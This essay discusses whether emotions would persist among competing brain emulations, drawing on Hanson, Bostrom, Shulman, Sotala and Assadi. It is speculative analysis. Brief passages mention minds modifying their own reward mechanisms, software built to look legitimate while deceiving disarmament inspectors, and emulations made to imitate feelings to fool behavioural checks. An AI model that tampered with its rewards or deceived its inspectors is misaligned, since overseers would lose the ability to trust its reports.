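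Hanson thinks that team members might be able to read one another's minds to some extent. A joke hinting that a colleague is slow would then be less informative, but it might be no less useful, because he probably knows already and the joke spares both of them from saying so. *Ruminations Regarding Characteristics of Quintessential Adult Communicative Play* calls this sort of playful talk exceedingly common among adults and says that people believe it serves both individual and social purposes, though researchers have studied it relatively little. An employer who removed his workers' sense of humour to save three minutes a day would therefore be taking a risk.

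### Sex without reproduction

Love and sexual desire are harder cases for Hanson, because he accepts that emulations might lose some of both without working any worse. He suggests they might suppress desire with adjustments that act like castration, perhaps with a switch to turn desire off and on.

But Hanson thinks it more likely that most emulations would go on wanting sex and romance, at least early on, because both are deeply embedded in human nature. He points out that eunuchs have often wanted to marry and have often had active sex lives. This suggests that emulations might still fall in love even if an employer turned down the hormones behind desire. Hanson also assumes that desire would last for a practical reason, because a world without it is harder to work out. That is reasonable in a book of predictions, but it isn't evidence that desire would last.

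In *The Future of Sex*, an Overcoming Bias post about our descendants in general, Hanson argues that lust, romance, attachment and jealousy would have new uses. Complex minds will still need long-term partners whose abilities and loyalties they can't see. Even looking inside another mind may not reveal these traits, because they are spread across the whole mind and show up best in its behaviour. People learn about them through courtship, as they flirt, test each other, get jealous and make up, and they gradually commit themselves as they learn more. Hanson expects our descendants to adapt these feelings for choosing and keeping partners in other projects, instead of inventing new tools.

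This partly answers Bostrom's point about auditors, since an auditor can't simply look up someone's loyalty if it isn't stored in one place. But emulations wouldn't need courtship to see how somebody behaves. Hanson's own book describes emulations who agree to be put into simulations they can't tell from reality at the time. In such a simulation, a firm could offer a hundred copies of a possible partner a bribe to betray it, and count how many accept. The firm would learn more about her loyalty this way than from three years of courtship.

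Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that people already have close and reliable allies without sleeping with them. One thought it strange that, if sex works so well, we hadn't evolved to use it to find business partners and friends. Hanson replied that humans do this to some extent, though perhaps less than bonobos. Another reader thought that sex would be ready for replacement once it no longer had a role in reproduction. The objection about friendship seems the most damaging, because it suggests that emulations could do without desire and rely on trust and affection, which they would need anyway.

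### A million wives and one husband

Hanson expects the most productive people to be married more often than others, so choosing them as originals would probably bring a lot of love into the emulated workforce, at least at the start. Copying a married engineer for her skills would also copy her love for her husband.

An excellent engineer's husband can't be married to all of her copies, but an employer could copy him too. If he is also an excellent engineer, the employer loses no productivity by doing so. If he is 10% less productive than the best person for his job, the couple produce 5% less than the best two people would. The employer then gains by keeping them together only if being together makes each of them just over 5% more productive. A happy marriage might do that for some people, but probably not for everyone.

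Emulations could also fall in love again. Hanson thinks they would be good at finding partners, because each could learn from her other copies which people had suited them. If a thousand copies of the engineer have been happy with copies of a certain accountant, the next one has a good idea of whom to meet. He also expects some emulations to let anyone copy them as lovers, so nobody would have to settle for a worse relationship than those copies could offer. If employers wanted somewhat more of one sex, men and women could still pair off, with partners running at different speeds or sending out different numbers of short-lived copies to work.

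Those short-lived copies have the most to lose. A copy of an engineer who is started in the morning and ended by evening would still love her husband, but she would never go home to him. If missing him took up part of her working day, her employer would have the same reason to weaken the feeling as with the lovesick insurance assessor. He would have much less reason to do this to the engineer he copies, especially if her marriage keeps her steady over the years, so she could go on loving her husband while thousands of her copies hardly thought about him.

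## Would emotions last once emulations can be redesigned?

Employers who can only choose and adjust human brains have to work with human emotions, but they wouldn't have to if they could take a brain apart and rebuild it. Small adjustments could also add up to a redesign that nobody planned. Suppose each successful change to an emulated lawyer replaces 1% of what is left of her original brain with something cheaper. After 100 changes, 37% of the original remains, and after 500, less than 1%. Her employer would compare each version with the one before it, so he might never compare the last version with the original lawyer.

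Hanson's predictions stop before emulations can be redesigned, because evidence about people becomes less useful as minds become less like people. He told MIT IDE that something else may happen after the brief era of emulations, "I know not what". In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also calls emulation "not a stable resting point".

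### Trading parts of minds

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom describes a scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which competition could take emulated minds apart. People first upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to isolate modules, the parts of a mind that do particular jobs such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different emulations. The modules may need some training before they can communicate.

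Modules from different brains would be much easier to connect if they shared a standard way of representing information. If 20 modules each represent information in their own way, connecting every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translators. With a common standard, each module needs only one translator, so 20 are enough. Modules that follow the standard are therefore more productive, which puts pressure on the rest to adopt it. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

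Emulations then start to pay for mental work they used to do themselves. A lawyer rents an arithmetic module when she does her accounts. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that examines her goals and makes her personal decisions. Bostrom compares emulations who keep doing these things themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they eventually lose out to more efficient competitors.

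Eventually, there may be no work left for human-like minds. The economy might consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, or systems as complex as a brain but built differently. Bostrom compares the colonies to corporations and states, which most people assume have no experiences beyond those of the people in them. If the modules had no experiences either, the economy could be extremely rich and inventive without benefiting anyone.

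In this story, feelings could disappear even if nobody dislikes them or sets out to remove them. Once an executive module tracks the lawyer's deadlines, she no longer needs uneasiness to remind her of them. Under the break-even rule, any working time she then spends feeling uneasy is a reason to remove the feeling.

Bostrom accepts that the scenario might not work. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive module, so the most efficient bundle could be about as large as a human mind. He points to a similar problem in economists' work on why firms exist. Firms employ their own staff when finding, briefing and checking contractors would cost more than it saved. If an arithmetic module saves the lawyer ten minutes a day but takes twelve minutes to brief, she is better off doing the arithmetic herself.

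It is much harder to explain to someone else why a client seems untrustworthy than to explain a sum, though. Judgements of this kind, in which feelings seem to play a large part, would therefore probably be among the last that emulations outsourced. But as Bostrom notes, minds like ours may be the best design only under the limits of human neurons. If a lawyer could send a contractor her whole impression of the client in a second, the difficulty of explaining it would no longer be an obstacle to outsourcing.

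### Motivation without pleasure or pain

Feelings could also disappear from minds that stay in one piece. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent that didn't inherit an animal's brain. A more advanced system might use an explicit utility function, which gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U*(*o*). The agent would then choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

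$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a lawyer can settle a case for $60,000 or go to trial with a 50% chance of winning $100,000. If her utility function simply counts dollars, settling scores 60,000 and a trial scores 50,000, so she settles. This calculation involves no emotion, whereas a human lawyer might settle because she dreads the trial or refuse because she is furious with the other side.

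The difficulty is choosing numbers for things that are harder to count than dollars. An employer who could write down all these numbers would have little need for the lawyer's judgement. An agent that learned the numbers from experience would have something that works much like human motivation, whether or not it felt anything.

Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that under all-pervasive competition, a thinking entity most needs a self-consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. Such a mechanism need not involve pleasure or pain, since a reward can be just a number in a program. Koene also expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward over time. An emulation who did this could make herself enjoy idleness. Employers would therefore prefer workers who can't or don't want to change what rewards them, but this gives employers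 no particular reason to keep the rewards human.

### The brain as old code

Hanson thinks human minds will last mainly because they are hard to take apart. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* (Hanson, 2019) treats brains and computer programs as two kinds of code. A programmer who needs a new program usually writes it from scratch. She keeps it modular, with parts that depend on one another as little as possible, so that she can change one part without having to change the others.

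Brains don't separate software from hardware, and they take up scarce space and energy. To add an ability, evolution had to grow more brain, delete something old, or organise what was already there more efficiently. Hanson thinks that eons of this produced a "big tangled package" that is very well integrated but hard to break into parts that work alone.

He also argues that ordinary software rots. As programmers adapt it to new conditions, it becomes more fragile and harder to change, until they have to rewrite it. He repeated this argument in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview. What people learn during their lives seems to rot too, since they become less flexible with age, but Hanson sees little sign of rot in the older systems that people use to learn. Emotions presumably belong mostly to those older systems, so an employer can retire an ageing lawyer and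 start a younger copy of her whose emotions still work well.

Hanson expects ordinary software to do small, separate tasks that change quickly, and brains to do tasks that depend on many others. Software might check 400 leases while an emulation decides whether the client should sign any of them. Fewer jobs would then need an emulation, so emotions would become rarer across the economy even if every emulation kept hers. However, the executive decisions that Bostrom's emulations outsource last are the kind of work Hanson expects brains to keep.

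Rafal Smigrodzki disagreed with Hanson on a futurist mailing list about how tangled human minds are. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, asked him to imagine dozens of old financial programs that all do similar work, with their source code lost and only the machine instructions remaining. It would be very hard to work out from these instructions how to write a clean, general financial program, and Hanson thinks it would be similarly hard to extract a generic mind from human brains.

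Smigrodzki replied that brains grow from a fairly small number of principles, which whole sciences study. He also pointed out that people can already move a limb through a few hundred electrodes and some software, bypassing the spinal cord and much of the brain. He expected emulations to keep their most important memories and attitudes and discard the rest. Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knows how many implementation details a brain needs besides its principles.

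I think Hanson is right about the electrodes. They replace a pathway between the brain and the muscles, where I would expect a fairly clear boundary, whereas an emotion that influences attention, memory and choice has no such obvious boundary. But Smigrodzki's point about principles could matter more in the long run. If researchers learned how a brain grows, they could grow one with different emotions instead of removing emotions from an adult brain.

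The close connection between emotions and other brain functions also protects emotions better from being removed than from being weakened. Antidepressants seem to dull feelings, and people developed them without first working out how to separate emotions from the rest of the brain's functions.

### How long would the tangle protect emotions?

Selection can simplify a system that nobody understands. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) gives the example of an experiment the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying it, then moved some of the copies to a fresh dish and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands without the unnecessary parts copied faster and took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

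Sotala fears that people will shed human traits in the same way as technology makes those traits unnecessary. Employers could try deleting parts of an emulation at random and keeping any copy that still worked. But Spiegelman's strands only had to be copied, while an emulated lawyer also has to practise law, which probably takes far more than 5% of her brain. Random deletion also works badly when two parts have to change together.

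A more awkward consequence of Hanson's argument is that if emotions are too entangled to remove from a brain, employers have more reason to stop using brains as soon as something else can do the work. Similarly, programmers usually replace old software they can't untangle.

Hanson (2019), in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, expects other software to take a long time to replace emulations. An old technology tends to last when its uses are varied, because the new one isn't better at all of them. People still walk although they have cars, and still build with wood although they have steel. Mental work is extremely varied. Computers also have an advantage over brains at present because their hardware keeps improving while brains stay the same. Emulations would share that hardware, so they might even win back some jobs that humans had lost. Hanson put the chance that his book would be a useful guide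 to a real future at 80%.

That confidence is harder to justify now. It rested partly on his view that human brains were far more general than artificial code could ever be, and AI has since closed much of that gap. Today's AI systems get most of their ability from training on data instead of from modules that programmers wrote by hand, so they may be nearly as tangled as brains. A tangled design can evidently be useful without an animal's emotions.

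Hanson measures the "long future" he expects for brain code in doublings of the economy, so even if he is right, it may not be long in calendar time. Shulman (2010) says in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks or less. At three weeks per doubling, twenty doublings take 60 weeks. To emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, that would seem like about 1,150 years.

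A fast-growing economy can also soon afford research that was once too expensive. If a redesign becomes *k* times more expensive, the extra delay before the economy can pay for it is

$$d \times \log_2 k$$

where *d* is the time the economy takes to double. With a doubling time of three weeks, a redesign that costs ten times as much arrives only ten weeks later. This assumes that money can buy an understanding of the brain, and some research takes time however many people work on it. But ten weeks would be about 190 years to researchers who ran a thousand times faster. The tangle could therefore protect emotions for many lifetimes as emulations experience them, and still leave human governments hardly any time to react.

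### When groups of copies compete

Shulman's paper is mainly about competition between groups of copies rather than individuals. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its aims. The abstract of his Oxford seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) compares such groups to social insects. Honeybees sting people even though they usually die afterwards, because stinging protects the hive, where their relatives reproduce.

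A superorganism's main advantage is that its members accept deletion. This lets it give each short task to a fresh copy of a worker at her best, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It can also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only those who learn most. Changes to the brain software would leave most test copies impaired or mentally ill, so experiments would be too expensive if every failed copy had a right to keep running.

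Suppose these methods only double a lawyer's output. A rival who refuses deletion would then cost twice as much per contract, while removing the brain structures best known for emotion might save half a percent of a lawyer's processing. Selection among groups would therefore act far more strongly against fear of deletion than against feelings whose only drawback is the computation they use.

But a lawyer might accept deletion without losing her fear of death. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought what matters is whether someone continues a person's memories and character. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer favoured the view that she dies. A lawyer who extended the survival view to her other copies might be terrified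 of death and still regard deletion as losing an afternoon's memories. Another might see deletion as death, but be as willing to die for her group as some soldiers are for their country. Superorganisms could therefore contain a lot of strong feeling, especially loyalty. Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to encourage loyalty. If she cared equally about two future copies of herself, she would want them to care equally about each other.

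A superorganism could also stop feelings from drifting by regularly replacing its members with fresh copies from one saved state. If the saved lawyer loves music, her copies will love it for as long as the group keeps using that saved state. However, Shulman thinks competition could force groups to adopt changes that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values. A group that kept the music-loving lawyer might then lose to one that adopted such changes.

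In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that selection would go so far. He argues that values may not be separable from the rest of a large mind, whereas Shulman seems to him to treat them as a small file that a group can copy into every member. He adds that copies who adapt to different jobs may develop different values. The group could prevent this by constantly resetting everyone to one version, but it would lose what each copy had learned, and the best all-round worker may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

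Evolution has also long shaped humans to work in loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making them much more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thinks ordinary contracts would achieve most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy's life will end when that copy can no longer pay for its hardware. This would select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but the selection would be much weaker than selection for devotion to a superorganism. If Hanson is right, copies would keep more of their ordinary concern for themselves, and competition would change their emotions less.

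### Controlling which minds prosper

If competition does lead to minds without feelings, Bostrom thinks that trying to stop such minds from arising would fail. Checking each copy before running it could prevent random errors, but new kinds of mind could also come from combining modules, adding abilities, or learning and growing up. Only a society that never changed could prevent all of that. Prevention would also come too late if some of the first people to upload already wanted to give up leisure and multiply.

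He would rather change which minds prosper. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds with the experiences and interests we value. Suppose an outsourced lawyer costs 60 dollars a day, a human-like one costs 100, and the government wants one lawyer in ten to be human-like. A tax of 4 dollars on each of the nine outsourced lawyers pays for a subsidy of 36 dollars for the tenth, so each of the ten costs employers 64 dollars. A ban on outsourcing would raise the cost of every lawyer to 100 dollars.

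People who value human-like minds could pay for them voluntarily, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Each donor might leave the expense to others. Outsourcers might grow powerful enough to seize other people's property or get the laws changed in their own favour. Human-like minds might also gradually stop valuing what makes them human-like. To guard against this last risk, he suggests that an emulation who wants to modify herself could first appoint an unmodified copy with the power to reverse the change. This might help a lawyer who accidentally lost her love of music, but not one who could no longer afford to keep it.

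If only one country taxed outsourcing, it would grow more slowly than its rivals. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process for long. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers more ways to avoid being pushed by competition into a future few people would choose. Its main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won fights over land. Nearly everyone ended up farming, although probably few people would have chosen it. Digital minds might similarly lose traits that had stopped being useful, as whales lost their feet.

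Assadi examines three conditions that could let people escape such pressure. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. Many governments could agree to restrict them without a central power, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, shared out their fishing grounds by drawing lots and moving along one spot each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders, for example, kept their way of life as long as farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

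If a future shaped by competition is unavoidable without at least one of these, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government}) \times P(\text{no agreement}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With values of 70%, 60% and 80%, for example, the product is about 34%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and the true probability could be higher, because a world government might have the power to protect feelings and not use it. Competition could also change what people want before they are able to stop it. Emulations who had lost all interest in play would have no reason to vote for its return.

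Superorganisms might make agreement easier. Shulman imagines two distrustful countries that inspect each other through joint teams of copies from both sides. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and their governments would regularly reset them to an earlier state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. But agreements that depend on software are vulnerable to cheating. Assadi describes a contest in which programmers wrote software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked legitimate but could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

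Such power could also be dangerous even if it works. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, fears that a global totalitarian state could last indefinitely, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its subjects would see no better life elsewhere. Hanson suspects that a world government would decay without competition. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. Assadi also points out that deliberate attempts to stop competition may not achieve much if competition shapes history more than decisions do, and Sotala expects all such attempts to fail.

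One reader of Sotala's essay asked why we should favor the present, since our descendants might prefer what they had become. This is a fair objection to protecting every human emotion exactly as it is, but a weaker objection to preventing Bostrom's mindless economy, because nobody would be there to prefer it.

A tax like Bostrom's would also require officials to decide which minds have feelings. If owners received a subsidy of 36 dollars a day for each human-like lawyer, every owner of an outsourced lawyer would have a reason to make it imitate human feelings. Inspectors who judged by behaviour would soon be subsidising lawyers that felt nothing.
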